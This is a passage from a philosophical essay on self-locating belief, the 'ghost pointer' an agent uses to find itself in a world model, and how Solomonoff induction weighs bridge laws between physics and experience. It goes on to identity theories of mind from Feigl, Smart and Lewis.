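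Perry's own solution leaves the objects of belief unchanged and distinguishes what a person believes from the state by which she believes it. Everyone ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same kind of state, which leads each of them to look in the cart. But each believes something different, because each belief is about a different person. Lewis thinks Perry's scheme works as well as his own but is more complicated. Perry still maintained in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022) that some indexicals are essential in the sense he had meant.

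Neither solution adds anything to the world. Lewis compares an impersonal description to a portable map printed without a "you are here" dot. The missing dot doesn't make the map a false picture of the countryside, as missing railways would, but the traveller can't find out from the map where they are.

### Stalnaker's attempt to do without centred beliefs

Robert Stalnaker has tried to explain the same cases using beliefs about whole worlds. *Stalnaker on self-location II*, a critical blog post that reconstructs his view, describes Lingens, an amnesiac who thinks he is Gustav Lauben and says "I am sad". The belief he expresses can't simply be that Lingens is sad, since he thinks Lingens is someone else. On Stalnaker's view, Lingens believes that the person producing that particular utterance is sad. The utterance is an event in the world, so this belief is true or false of the world as a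 whole.

Stalnaker treats uncertainty about the time in the same way. In the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, a woman wakes on Monday without knowing which day it is. She knows that if a coin landed tails, she wakes on both Monday and Tuesday and can't tell the two awakenings apart. On Stalnaker's account, her present thought is a particular event, and she doesn't know whether she lives in a world where that event happens on Monday or one where it happens on Tuesday.

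The same move would give each of Lewis's gods a fact to learn, namely which mountain this thought is occurring on. But a god with a complete list of thoughts and their locations might still wonder which of them he is having. Stalnaker has to deny that this is possible. In his model of belief, centres link the believer to the worlds she considers but carry no information of their own. On this view, a believer who has a full description of the world is never unsure where in it she is.

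The post's objection is that this gives believers knowledge they have no way of getting. If two reasoners, A and B, start with no information at all, then on Stalnaker's view A can never have considered the possibility of being B in the world they actually share, even though she has no information that rules it out. The view also makes action hard to explain. Suppose two people want to meet, and both know that the first must turn left and the second right. They have the same beliefs and desires about the world, yet they turn in different directions. Centred beliefs easily explain this, because each person has a different belief about who she is. Stalnaker could say that the links make the difference, but according to the post he never explains how. Someone building an agent would have to build those links.

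### The ghost pointer in a robot with a floor plan

Suppose that two delivery robots of the same model work in a warehouse. Ceiling cameras send both of them the same floor plan, which includes the robots themselves:

| Entry | Position | Facing | Battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | West corridor | North | 10% |
| R2 | East corridor | North | 90% |

Each robot should go to the charger when its own battery falls below 20 per cent. R1's program can work out from the plan that R1 will soon run flat and that the charger is free. It can't work out from the plan alone whether to go there.

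"Ghost pointer" is a descriptive term for what the program needs, a tag on one entry in its model. In R1 it would work like this:

1. The model contains an entry for each robot, including R1.
2. The tag marks R1's entry as the source of the program's inputs. To predict its next camera image, the program works out what is visible from R1's position and compares the prediction with the image that arrives.
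3. The tag marks the same entry as the target of the program's decisions. To compare turning left with turning right, the program changes R1's movement in the model, leaves R2 on its expected course and looks at the results.

If someone deletes the tag, the plan still shows the same robots in the same places with the same batteries, so an engineer using it would find nothing missing. But the robot no longer knows which viewpoint to predict from or whose movements it is choosing.

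Moving the tag to the wrong entry does more damage. If R1's program tags R2, R1 reads its own battery as 90 per cent full, continues its deliveries and runs out of power in the corridor, even though its floor plan contains no mistakes. The human equivalent is Heimson, a madman in one of Perry's examples who believes that he is David Hume. Lewis says that Heimson and Hume both ascribe to themselves the property of being Hume, but only Hume has it.

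The robot can treat the position of the tag as a hypothesis. Suppose that a fire extinguisher hangs in the west corridor, and that the robot's detector reports a red object nine times out of ten there and one time out of ten in the east corridor. If the robot starts out undecided between the two entries, one report raises its probability of being R1 from 0.5 to 0.9. A second, independent report raises it to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99. The robot's confidence in the floor plan hasn't changed. Probability has only moved from one centre to another within the same world. The robot could also turn left and watch which entry turns, provided that R2 doesn't turn at the same moment. (Perfect duplicates, and the number of bits it takes to specify a tag, raise further problems.)

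The tag that R1's program puts on R1 is itself a pattern of charges in R1's memory, so a plan detailed enough to include the robots' memories would record it, and would have to change if the tag were deleted. That plan would state that R1's program tags R1 and that R2's program tags R2, but either robot could read both statements without learning which robot it was. The tag doesn't pick out anything extra, because the robot it marks was already on the plan.

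### Does an agent need a tag?

The tag doesn't have to resemble the word "I". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes creatures imagined by the philosopher Ruth Millikan, each with a private name that it uses only in thoughts about itself. R1's program could use the label "R1" in this way, as long as its code treated that label differently from "R2". So the ghost pointer seems to depend on how the rest of the program uses an entry, whatever the entry is called.

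A program can also have a pointer without a separate tag. If R1 stores the charger's position as "40 metres ahead", it has measured the distance from itself, so removing all self-reference would require rewriting that line too. Even a proper name can contain an implicit pointer. *Self-locating priors, primary intensions, and cosmological measures* considers the hypothesis that trillions of intelligent lizards live near the star Tau Ceti. People identify Tau Ceti by its relation to their own position, so the hypothesis also places the lizards somewhere other than here, even though it looks like an impersonal claim about the universe.

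Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further and deny that beliefs of this kind play any special role. They compare Perry's story to one in which a shopper is looking for Clark Kent, keeps passing Superman and finally realises that they are the same man. This is a Frege puzzle, which arises when someone knows one thing under two names. Torre and Weber, in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*, reply that objective information alone can't solve Perry's kind of puzzle. The shopper only needs to learn that Clark Kent is Superman, but a robot that learns that R1 is the robot in the west corridor still has to find out whether it is R1.

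Cappelen and Dever's other argument is harder to answer. Suppose Mike's trousers catch fire while his friend Andy is watching. Both believe that Mike's trousers are on fire, and both want Mike to drop to the ground and roll. Cappelen and Dever say that only Mike does so because only Mike can, and that no special belief about himself is needed to explain why he does.

Suppose both robots' programs work out that R1 should charge, and both send the command "R1, go to the charger" to their own wheels. If each set of wheels ignores commands addressed to the other robot, only R1 moves, and neither program needs a tag. But each set of wheels must then store its own robot's address. The designer has moved the link between the plan and the body that carries it out from the world model into the hardware. Cappelen and Dever may therefore be right that an agent can act without a belief about which thing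 it is. The link must still exist somewhere, though, and there is good reason to keep it in the model if a machine chooses among its own possible movements by consulting a shared map.

Error correction is another reason for a mind to pick itself out. Perlis argues in *Consciousness as Self-Function* that an agent needs a robust concept of itself in its world model to notice its errors as its own and correct them. R1 may see a crushed box on the floor plan, but it has no reason to change how it drives until it works out that R1 crushed the box and that it is R1. Perlis adds that the agent must also be able to recognise its world model as part of itself.

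### How a brain might build the tag

Thomas Metzinger (2004), in *The Subjectivity of Subjective Experience*, argues that selves don't exist as things in the world, only self-models do. A self-model is the part of the brain's model of the world that represents the person's own body, feelings and thoughts. The brain also models other people. According to Metzinger, the self-model differs from those models because only it has a continuous source of input from inside the body, including signals from the gut, the joints and the organs of balance.

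This closely matches the part of the ghost pointer that marks the source of inputs. When the signals become ambiguous, other evidence can change the model. After some time in space, astronauts tend to lose their sense of which end of the body is up. A colleague can restore it by touching the sole of an astronaut's foot, or reverse it by tapping the astronaut's head.

Phantom limbs complicate the account. Metzinger cites studies in which at least 20 per cent of people born without a limb reported feeling one. The self-models of people who feel such a limb include a part that never sent any signals. His account can accommodate this if the internal source includes activity that the brain generates by itself, as the pain researcher Ronald Melzack proposed. But then the tag doesn't depend entirely on signals from the body.

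Brain damage can separate the tag's two jobs. Metzinger describes a 68-year-old woman whose left hand, after a stroke in the fibres joining the halves of her brain, would unbutton her gown, crush cups and fight with her right hand while she was on the phone. On his interpretation, she still experienced the arm as hers, but her brain could not include the causes of the arm's actions in her self-model. In terms of the robot, the arm's entry was still tagged as a source of inputs but no longer as a target of decisions. One patient can't establish how healthy brains work, but the case suggests that experiencing a limb as one's own and experiencing its movements as one's own depend on different processes.

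Steven Byrnes, who researches brain algorithms and AI safety, bases his account on thinking rather than the body. He observes that the cortex can pursue roughly one line of thought at a time. A brain that learns to predict its own activity will detect this pattern, and Byrnes proposes that it represents the pattern as a container, "awareness", which can hold any thought but only one at a time. Thinking of an apple is therefore different from thinking that an apple is on one's mind. People regard an action as intentional when, just before acting, they think that the action is on their mind.

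Byrnes considers this model of awareness mostly accurate, except over fractions of a second. For example, people remember the word "smile" as a smooth sequence of sounds that made sense from the start, although the brain needed a moment to work out which word it was. The container, which represents what the brain is thinking about, is only part of a mind's pointer to itself. Byrnes treats the idea of an agent that causes the decisions as a further ingredient.

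The two accounts are compatible, since Metzinger's describes how a brain might tag a body and Byrnes's describes how it might represent a process. A robot may need to do both. If R1's program runs on a computer in the basement, the robot in the corridor supplies its inputs and carries out its decisions, but a flood in the basement would stop the program. A program that tagged only the robot would have no reason to treat the flood as a threat to itself, much as AIXI has no reason to treat the anvil as one.

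### Which one is me, and what is it like there?

A pointer specifies the position from which R1's program predicts. The data that will arrive there also depends on the reader program. If an engineer replaces R1's ordinary camera with one that detects heat, the reader program has to change, although the tag stays on the same entry. If R1 drives to the east corridor with its old camera, the same reader program returns a different image because the tagged entry has moved.

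The distinction is easy to miss in debates about consciousness because the two kinds of ignorance look alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that arguments like Lewis's have the same form as Frank Jackson's knowledge argument against materialism, in which a person knows all the physical facts and still learns something on first seeing colour. In both arguments, someone has all the knowledge of one kind and still lacks something. But telling one of Lewis's gods which mountain he lives on wouldn't, on the face of it, teach anyone what blue looks like. Whether self-reference can also explain Jackson's case, and so remove the need for a bridge law, is a separate question.

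Metzinger tries to explain how a self-model gives rise to a felt self through what he calls transparency. People can't recognise their self-model as a model, so they take themselves to be in direct contact with what it represents. This plausibly explains why a system would be convinced that it is a self, but a critic can still raise the hard problem and ask why having that conviction feels like anything.

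The philosopher Richard Brown's theory of consciousness, discussed in *Indexical Unity*, separates the two parts explicitly. It concerns higher-order representations, which are states by which a mind represents its own mental states. Brown says such a state has pointer content, which fixes the mental state it is about, and descriptive content, which determines what the experience is like. His theory implies that a creature with the pointers but no active descriptions could deal with its surroundings normally, but there would be nothing it was like to be that creature. He draws this conclusion from the theory, not from observing such a creature. Brown's pointers pick out mental states, whereas a ghost pointer picks out a body or a process.

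There is at least testimony for the reverse case, experience without a pointer. Metzinger describes complete depersonalization and some mystical states as conscious experience without a first-person perspective. He warns that the reports are doubtful evidence, because a person who describes such an episode claims to remember, as part of her own life, an experience that was not anyone's. If she could still control her body at the time, her brain must have kept a working link between its decisions and that body, even if she no longer felt like anyone in particular.

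## What the pointer and the bridge add to a theory's length

R1 had only two entries to choose between on its floor plan, so it needed only one bit to identify which robot it was. A theory of the whole physical world contains vastly more places, so its pointer takes more bits, and its reader program adds still more. A few writers have used these added lengths under Solomonoff induction to argue about which bridge laws our world has.

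### The price of each part

Let x be the data so far, written as a string of 0s and 1s, and let U be a universal machine, which is a computer that can run any program. The Solomonoff prior of x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where the sum covers every program p that makes U print a string starting with x, and ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits. (Programs that differ only in bits U has not read by the time it prints x count once.) M(x) is the chance that U would print x if someone chose its program by tossing a coin for each bit. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x with a 1 added to the end.

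Suppose a program consists of a world description W, a pointer L and a reader program R. Their lengths add, so their weights multiply:

2^(−ℓ(p)) = 2^(−ℓ(W)) × 2^(−ℓ(L)) × 2^(−ℓ(R))

This ignores the few bits needed to join the parts together.

As an invented example, take a world description of 500 bits with 2^30 places, about a billion, where the reasoner might be. If no place is easier to describe than any other, the pointer needs 30 bits, because each bit halves the number of candidates. Two theories share this world and this pointer but have different reader programs:

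| Part | Theory A | Theory B |
|---|---|---|
| World description | 500 bits | 500 bits |
| Pointer | 30 bits | 30 bits |
| Reader program | 220 bits | 200 bits |
| Total | 750 bits | 730 bits |

Theory B is 20 bits shorter than Theory A, so it starts with 2^20 (about a million) times the weight. The world description and the pointer cancel out, so people can argue about which bridge is simpler without knowing the final laws of physics.

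Data can overturn such odds quickly. If Theory A correctly predicts every new bit with certainty while Theory B gives each one a probability of one half, the two theories are equally probable after 20 bits. After 30, Theory A is about a thousand times as probable as Theory B. But if both theories always make the same predictions, the odds between them never change.

The length of the pointer can depend on the reader program. Hal Finney, a computer scientist who wrote about these questions on mailing lists, estimated in 2005 that about 300 bits would locate a brain-sized region in the visible universe. The visible universe has room for roughly 3 × 10^83 brains, or about 2^277, so a pointer to one of these regions would need about 277 bits, close to his estimate. If the reader program could recognise living human brains, the pointer would need only 33 bits to pick one from a numbered list of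 eight billion. The total would be shorter if the extra code took fewer than about 240 bits. Recognising a brain from raw physics probably takes far more than that, but in other cases a longer reader program might allow a shorter pointer.

The shortest program might merge these parts, as *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* grants, though someone who analyzed the code might still find the division between them. The formula also doesn't require a description of the world. *Law without law*, for example, applies universal induction to an observer's state alone.

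### Which machine does the counting?

A program's length depends on the machine that runs it. If a second machine, V, can simulate U with an interpreter of c bits, the shortest description of anything is at most c bits longer on V than on U. But c can easily be hundreds of bits, so a 20-bit advantage on one machine may be a disadvantage on another. Someone could design a machine on which Theory A's reader program is a single built-in instruction.

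Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had earlier proposed a theory of observers based on this prior, wrote in a 2007 post that there are infinitely many universal machines and that he saw no reason to prefer one. He added that nobody knows what such a reason would look like. He later reprinted the post in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*.

Defenders of Solomonoff induction usually reply that the choice of machine stops mattering in the long run, because with enough data, predictors built on different machines almost certainly come to agree. This is a good reply for questions about prediction, but it doesn't help with two bridges that predict the same data, because no amount of data changes the relative weights they start with on a given machine. Arguments about which of two equally accurate bridges is simpler therefore depend more on the choice of machine than ordinary scientific arguments do.

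In practice, people imagine writing the programs in an ordinary language such as Python and take large differences in length more seriously than small ones. That seems sensible, but nobody has proved that it leads to the truth.

### Code that reads a camera

In two 2012 comments on LessWrong, the researcher Carl Shulman connected Solomonoff induction with Chalmers's psychophysical laws. He imagined a reasoner that predicts the data from a robot's camera using a program that simulates the universe and then extracts that camera's data from the simulation. Shulman called the extra code that extracts the data directly analogous to psychophysical laws.

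Like Chalmers's laws, the extra code leaves physics unchanged. But the code for a camera includes a pointer, while a psychophysical law applies to every suitable system without singling one out. The reasoner needs the code whether or not the camera has experiences, so the code, like Cai's bridge hypotheses, is not evidence of an extra law of nature.

Shulman also asked what would happen if technicians rebuilt the camera from different materials that did the same job. A reader program might follow the original material or the function. If the program that follows the material is shorter, the reasoner expects its data to change or stop when the technicians finish. If the rebuilt camera keeps sending the same reasoner pictures, that prediction fails, and the reasoner shifts weight to programs that follow the function. A philosopher who thinks that material matters to experience could reply that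 the data would have arrived even if the experience had changed.

### Duplicates and easily specified observers

Shulman also asked about copying. Suppose an engineer makes an exact duplicate of R1 overnight, including its memory, and puts the two robots in separate rooms. When their cameras switch on, one will see a red wall and the other a blue wall. Until then, the two robots have the same data. If pointers to the two robots are equally long, each robot assigns red and blue a probability of one half. A program that tracked both cameras would be longer, and its output would match neither robot's data.

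Adding a tall radio mast beside the red room can change the weights. If "the robot nearest the mast" is 10 bits shorter than any description of the other robot, the weights differ by a factor of 1,024. Both programs will then assign red a probability of about 99.9 per cent, and one of them will be wrong. The mast has no effect on either robot's circuits, so this rule for forming beliefs is hard to accept.

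Dai's proposal, UDASSA, accepts such differences. The name combines "universal distribution", which is the Solomonoff prior, and "absolute self-selection assumption". The assumption concerns observer-moments, which are moments of experience too brief to contain a noticeable change. Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* says that a person should think of the present observer-moment as a random draw from all observer-moments, with those that have shorter descriptions more likely to be drawn.

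The proposal needs to add the pointer's length to the theory's length because of programs that count. A very short program can print 1, 2, 3 and so on forever, and will eventually print a number that encodes any given observer-moment. In *possibilities for I and Q*, Dai (1998) considered giving each observer-moment the full weight of its world, but rejected the idea because these counting worlds would outweigh all the others. Adding the pointer's length solves the problem, since specifying the right number's position in the list takes about as many bits as writing the number out.

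Finney gave the contribution of one universe to an observer-moment as 2^(−(n+m)), where n is the length of the program that produces the universe and m is the length of the program that finds and reads the observer. He guessed that m is less than 1,000 bits for a person in our universe, while a record of the observer-moment itself takes gigabytes. If so, the two programs together explain a person's experience far more briefly than a program that lists it. He admitted that this estimate ignores the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the universe keeps splitting. If the pointer had to specify one branch, it could become longer than the record, and he had no solution.

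Under this rule, large, slow brains have more weight than small, fast ones because they are easier to find. Finney tentatively accepted this, along with the implication that moving one's mind to a tiny, fast computer might be like taking a large risk of death. *Re: Qualia and the Galactic Loony Bin* (1999), a reply to Dai on another mailing list, called the approach promising but objected that it contradicts the standard computationalist premise that it doesn't matter what the computer is made of.

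A person's location also affects their weight. *UDASSA*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, observes that if one person's position takes k more bits to specify than another's, the first has 2^k times less weight. A person's weight could therefore change as they walked around a park, without their noticing. This may be harmless if the weight is a prior over hypotheses, because a person who looks around soon learns where they are, but it is much stranger if the weight is meant to be how much of a person's experience there is.

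It is also not entirely clear whether copying adds weight. Dai had given up UDASSA by 2007, partly because of a case in which a mad scientist uploads a person into a computer and throws a ten-sided die. If it lands on 0, the scientist makes 90 extra copies of the person. The person then guesses whether the die landed on 0, and a correct guess earns money for their family. There are ten universes, one for each result, with 91 copies in the universe where the die landed on 0 and one in each of the others. Dai therefore took the absolute self-selection assumption to give 0 a probability of 91/100. He would still guess "not 0", because that guess supports the family in nine of the ten universes.

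A commenter under the reposted argument replied that the probability of 0 should stay at 1/10, because the pointer has to specify which copy the person is. Which answer is right depends on how the shortest pointers work. If each pointer is a set of coordinates of the same length, there are 91 equally good pointers in the universe with the copies and only one in each of the others, which gives Dai's figure. If the pointer is instead an instruction to search for the person's program, it needs about 6.5 more bits where there are 91 copies than where there is one, to choose among them. Each of the 91 then has 1/91 of the weight of a single copy, so the total is unchanged and the probability is 1/10. Nobody knows which method gives the shorter program.

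Dai's reason for guessing "not 0" doesn't depend on the answer. He cared about what happened to his family in each universe, and the number of copies making the guess had no effect on that. Another commenter saw no conflict, since the probability of finding oneself in a universe can differ from the best guess to commit to in advance. This reply keeps the probability but makes it much less useful for deciding what to do.

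Dai had already raised a harder case in *consciousness based on information or computation?* (1999). He thought that two computers independently running the same conscious program should contribute twice as much as one. But suppose the second computer merely copies the first one's state after every step, so that it passes through the same states without computing any of them. Deciding whether it counts requires a definition of running a program.

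### The argument for a physical property

The missing definition is central to the argument in *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?*, which tries to get from program length to the nature of consciousness. It has five premises:

1. We should believe what Solomonoff induction would believe.
2. To predict our observations, we should use a model made up of a complete physics, a bridge that returns the experience at any region of space and time, and a pointer to our own region.
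3. Bridges that read computations are more complex than bridges that read a physical property.
4. Physical-property bridges fit the data of experience at least as well.
5. Our theory of consciousness should be the same as our theory of these bridges.

If all five are true, we should prefer the physical-property view to computationalism. The argument is interesting because many computationalists already like Solomonoff induction and could accept most of the premises. The post's writer is one of those who find the conclusion hard to believe.

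The third premise rests on the claim that computers work in layers. Electrical components make up logic gates, the gates carry out machine code, the machine code runs a programming language, and the language runs an application. A reader program for the electromagnetic field only has to pick out the field, while one for the application, on this account, has to pick out something physical and then interpret every layer above it. If there are five layers and each takes 40 bits, the total is 200 bits, and the odds against the computational bridge are about 10^60 to one.

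According to the post, cube_flipper also complains that computational bridges are arbitrary. A voltage could stand for a 1 or a 0. A reasoner can find out which convention fits its own data, but it has no data about anyone else's experience, so it can't tell whether the same convention applies to them. This raises the old question of whether your red is the same as mine. A physical-property theory can answer it with a rule that a certain field pattern is red wherever it occurs. But this rule assumes that the same pattern always goes with the same experience, and the reasoner has no data about other people's experience to test that assumption.

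The first premise is vulnerable to the choice of machine. The post's writer prefers Garrabrant induction, a method designed for reasoners with limited computing power, but thinks any good replacement for Solomonoff induction would still favour simpler theories. This is probably right, though a general preference for simplicity is a much weaker claim than odds of 10^60 to one.

The fourth premise matters because the data could easily outweigh a difference in length. Someone might try to test the premise by changing a brain's physical properties while preserving its computations, but the two sides already disagree about what the person's report would prove. If the data can't separate the two bridges, we have to choose between them by length, and more data will never remove the effect of the choice of machine.

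Without the fifth premise, a reasoner could accept a physical-property bridge for itself and computationalism for everyone else. A rule that treats everyone alike is shorter than one with an exception, but both would fit the reasoner's own data.

### Does a rock run every program?

The third premise is hard to assess without knowing what a computational reader program would have to detect. If any object can count as running any computation, no such program could work, however long. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar claim in *Representation and Reality* (1988), arguing that every ordinary physical object carries out every finite automaton (a machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them).

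Take an automaton that alternates between states A and B, and watch a rock for four minutes. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because its temperature and the forces on it keep changing, so we can call its states during the four minutes r1, r2, r3 and r4. Now define A as "r1 or r3" and B as "r2 or r4". Under this mapping, the rock goes through A, B, A, B, just as the automaton does. The same trick works for any sequence of states, including that of a program that supposedly has experiences. (For automata with inputs and outputs, Putnam's claim is more limited, since the object must at least produce the right outputs.)

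Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that the mapping describes only what the rock happened to do. A system carries out a computation only if it would also have followed the rules had it started in another state or had its surroundings been slightly different. If someone had warmed the rock in the first minute, it would have entered a state that isn't on the list, and the mapping doesn't specify what would have come next.

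He found that this requirement was too weak. An object that contains a reliable clock and a dial that can be set to different positions satisfies it for any automaton without inputs. He then turned to combinatorial-state automata, as Bostrom (1999) explains in *Re: Computability of consciousness*. The state of such an automaton is a list of parts, like the cells of a computer's memory. Each part must correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another in the way the rules require. A machine with 1,000 on-off parts has 2^1000 possible states, and the rules must hold for all of them, even though the machine will visit only a tiny fraction. A rock almost certainly has no set of parts that meets these conditions for a complex program.

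A commenter on *We need a theory of anthropic measure binding*, by mako yass (2021), doubts that any such definition can be objective. The commenter argues that a real pocket calculator receives only one particular set of inputs, so talk of other inputs it "could" have had reflects an observer's uncertainty. But a reader program with a full simulation of physics could change the calculator's input and rerun the simulation to compute what would happen, which doesn't require any uncertainty.

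Lerchner argues more broadly that symbolic computation is a "mapmaker-dependent description" rather than a process in physics itself, because an experiencing agent first has to divide continuous physics into a finite set of meaningful states. If he is right, a computational bridge presupposes the experience it is supposed to predict. Chalmers's definition weakens this objection, because once someone has proposed a division, physics determines whether the parts follow the computation's rules. But the definition doesn't specify which of several successful divisions matters for experience.

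Finney suggested in *Computability of consciousness* (1999) that description length could settle which systems run which programs. He saw three plausible claims that can't all be true: which program a system runs is a matter of interpretation, running the right program creates a conscious being, and which conscious beings exist is an objective matter. He was inclined to reject the first. Someone could find Einstein's mind in a sofa, but only with an elaborate mapping from the sofa's physical events to Einstein's thoughts. The mapping from Einstein's brain is much simpler.

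A mapping from an unrelated sofa to a history of a billion bits has to contain nearly all of those bits. Like a bridge that lists Cai's past colours, it fails because it contains the information it is supposed to derive from the physical description.

An encrypted brain falls between these extremes. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on scrambled data without unscrambling them. In a thought experiment that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson credits to Andy Drucker, someone runs an encrypted simulation of a brain and hides the only key in another galaxy. To anyone nearby, the computer seems to be shuffling random strings. Unlike the sofa, however, the simulation has a key, so on Rice's account of UDASSA a fairly short reader program can still extract the mind, though it has to locate both the computer and the key. If each takes 300 bits to find, having to locate the second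 reduces the weight by a factor of 2^300.

Finney listed three weaknesses of his own proposal. First, nobody can compute the length of the shortest mapping in general. Second, a specially designed measuring machine could make the sofa look simple, which is the problem of the universal machine again. Third, the method gives a degree of fit, where we might have expected a yes or a no about whether a conscious being exists. This may be tolerable, since some philosophers think there are borderline cases of consciousness.

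### How long is a computational reader?

If a short definition of implementation exists, the argument from layers fails. When machine code runs on a chip and a program runs on the machine code, the program also runs on the chip. A general definition could therefore apply directly to the chip and the program, without describing the levels in between. The reader program would contain the definition and a search method, and its length would be the same for five layers as for fifty. Chalmers's definition takes a few paragraphs of English and doesn't get longer with more layers, though nobody has turned it into code that works on raw physics.

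The search might take longer than the age of the universe, but Solomonoff induction doesn't penalize running time. The reply is therefore weaker for someone who rejects the first premise in favour of a method for reasoners with limited computing power. A short program that never finishes is useless to them, and explicit descriptions of the layers might be worth the extra length.

*Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* anticipates part of this reply. Its writer has a strong intuition that a simple theory of implementation exists, but notes that it might not be computable, in which case no program could contain it. Even a computable theory would have to be shorter than a physical-property bridge. The writer finds this hard to believe, because such a bridge can directly read the world description, which is already in physical terms.

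That gives too little weight to the rest of the physical-property bridge. The selection law, which finds the electromagnetic field in a physical description, may take only a few bits, because the description already has a name for the field. But the reader program also needs a decoding law that turns field patterns into the look of blue, the taste of coffee and the difference between hearing "charger" and hearing "corridor". If brains distinguish those words by how their cells are organized, a field-reading program has to recover that organization from the field. It may then need much of the machinery that was supposed to make the rival program so long.

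A computational bridge also has a decoding problem, since a definition of implementation determines which programs a brain runs but not what running them feels like. The decoding laws may well be the longest part of both theories. No one has written these laws for either theory, so the claim that one theory is shorter overall is a guess.

The two sides may not even agree on what the reader program should print, although Premise 4 refers to "the data of experience" as if they did. A supporter of the field theory might include fine details of the field in the record of experience. To a computationalist, those details are noise, and having to reproduce them would make a computational bridge unfairly long. But if the details do affect experience, leaving them out would be equally unfair to the field theory.

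### Laws that physics might already contain

Some commenters on the 2025 post and on related discussions object to counting the length of bridge laws at all. In their view, experience follows logically from a complete physics, so a bridge law is implicit in the world description and adds nothing to its length. A program's consequences don't make the program longer. For example, the rules of the Game of Life stay the same length after someone notices that they produce gliders, the small patterns that travel across the grid.

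If this is true of experience, any bridge law would add zero bits to the length of a theory of the world, so neither a computational law nor a physical-property law could be preferred for being shorter. Implicit laws would also apply to everyone, since it is hard to see how the same physics could logically imply experience in one person and not in a physical duplicate. Chalmers and the physicalists have long disagreed about whether experience follows from physics.

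Yet a program that prints a particular person's data still needs a reader program, because a program doesn't print everything that its output logically implies. A short program that generates the digits of pi forever determines the millionth digit, but to print only that digit, it needs an added instruction to count to a million and stop. Similarly, a simulation of gas molecules determines the temperature, but a program that predicts a thermometer's readings also needs code to find the thermometer and work out what it displays.

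A theory's length can therefore mean two things. The shortest description of the world includes a bridge law only if the law is explicit, as Chalmers thinks it is. The shortest program that prints one observer's data includes a pointer and a reader program on every view. Solomonoff induction uses only the length of that program. Its preference for short programs doesn't count against Chalmers in the way one might expect, because his physicalist opponents also need reader code. The need for that code doesn't support him either, because a program that prints a thermometer's data needs it too.

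A physicalist who thinks bridge laws are implicit therefore has another reason to doubt the fifth premise. A program that reads the field could be the shortest one that predicts what someone will see because the field is the easiest physical sign to read, even if the field isn't what makes the person conscious.

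## Removing the bridge by identity, entailment or denial

A physicalist who says nature contains no bridge laws still has to explain why a certain kind of brain activity goes with seeing blue. Identity theorists answer that the activity and the experience are one thing, so there are not two things for a law to link. Other physicalists hold that the physical facts imply the experience, much as facts about molecules imply facts about water. Illusionists deny that anyone has experiences of the kind Chalmers describes, and try to explain why people are so sure they do.

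### Laws that dangle

In the 1950s, the philosopher Herbert Feigl described how laws linking brains to experience would differ from other scientific laws. Most connect events that several observers can check, while a psychophysical law would connect one such event to a private experience. Nobody could derive such a law even from the most advanced future physics. If experiences have no effects on the brain, the law would make no difference to anything a scientist could observe. Feigl called such laws "nomological danglers" ("nomological" means "to do with laws") because they would hang from the network of scientific laws without supporting anything else in it.

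Smart (1959), in *Sensations and Brain Processes*, took up this complaint and added that new fundamental laws should concern simple constituents such as particles, not arrangements of perhaps billions of neurons. He wrote that psychophysical laws have a queer "smell", but admitted that this part of his case was largely "a confession of faith".

Smart's alternative was that sensations are brain processes. Calling the two correlated would treat them as separate things, since a detective can correlate footprints with a burglar, but not the burglar with himself. Smart didn't claim that "I see blue" means the same as a sentence about neurons. People who talked about lightning were talking about an electrical discharge long before anyone knew it was one. In the same way, someone who has never heard of neurons can report a brain process by reporting a sensation.

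Smart was least confident of his answer to an objection he credited to the philosopher Max Black. People discovered that the morning star is the evening star because the planet has two distinct properties, one visible at dawn and the other at dusk. If a sensation of yellow is a brain process, the process also seems to need two properties, one that neuroscientists detect and one that the person notices. The second looks non-physical, and a law would have to link it to the first. *Mind-Body Identity and Irreducible Properties* warns that irreducible properties of brain processes would dangle just as objectionably as irreducible sensations.

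Smart replied that a report of a sensation doesn't mention any special property. Someone who reports a yellowish-orange after-image is roughly saying that something is going on in them that resembles what goes on when they really see an orange in good light. He called this wording topic-neutral because it leaves open what is going on. Similarly, "Someone is in the room" can be true because the doctor is in the room, even if the speaker has never heard of doctors.

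This reply works only if people can notice that two things are alike without knowing in what respect, and Smart wasn't sure they can. They probably can, since most people recognise a friend's voice without being able to say what is distinctive about it. But a person looking at the sky seems to know more about the experience than its resemblance to certain others, and the topic-neutral analysis leaves out this further knowledge.

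Smart accepted that no experiment could decide between his theory and epiphenomenalism, the view that brain processes cause experiences which themselves cause nothing. He compared the choice to one in nineteenth-century geology, when the naturalist Philip Gosse proposed that God had created the Earth about 6,000 years ago with the fossils already in the rocks. No evidence can refute Gosse's theory, but it leaves millions of facts about fossils unexplained. Smart thought that dualism similarly requires us to accept a large number of unexplained laws. *Are Sensations Still Brain Processes?* lists among his central theses the claim that we should judge theories of this kind by virtues such as simplicity, because they make no competing predictions. The comparison with Gosse is a little unfair to Chalmers, who hopes for a short list of psychophysical laws.

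David Lewis thought that identity theorists could do without the appeal to simplicity. In *An Argument for the Identity Theory* (1966), he argued that anyone who expects physical events to have purely physical explanations must accept the identity. On his view, we define an experience by its typical causes and effects. Pain, for example, is the state that injuries typically cause and that makes people wince and pull away. Physiologists then discover which state has these causes and effects. If it is the firing of C-fibres (nerve fibres that philosophers use as a stand-in for the true answer), then pain is the firing of C-fibres. The identity follows from the definition and the discovery, without a bridge law. But Chalmers would reject the definition, since he thinks that a state could have all of pain's causes and effects without hurting.

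Smart also said that nobody yet knew which brain processes are experiences. An identity theory therefore needs the same information that a selection law would supply, though it doesn't treat that information as a law.

### Kripke's argument

Smart and Lewis took the identity to be contingent, meaning it is true but could have been false. According to *Kripke on Mind Body Identity* (2015), identity theorists thought the same about water and H2O, and Saul Kripke argued that they were wrong about both.

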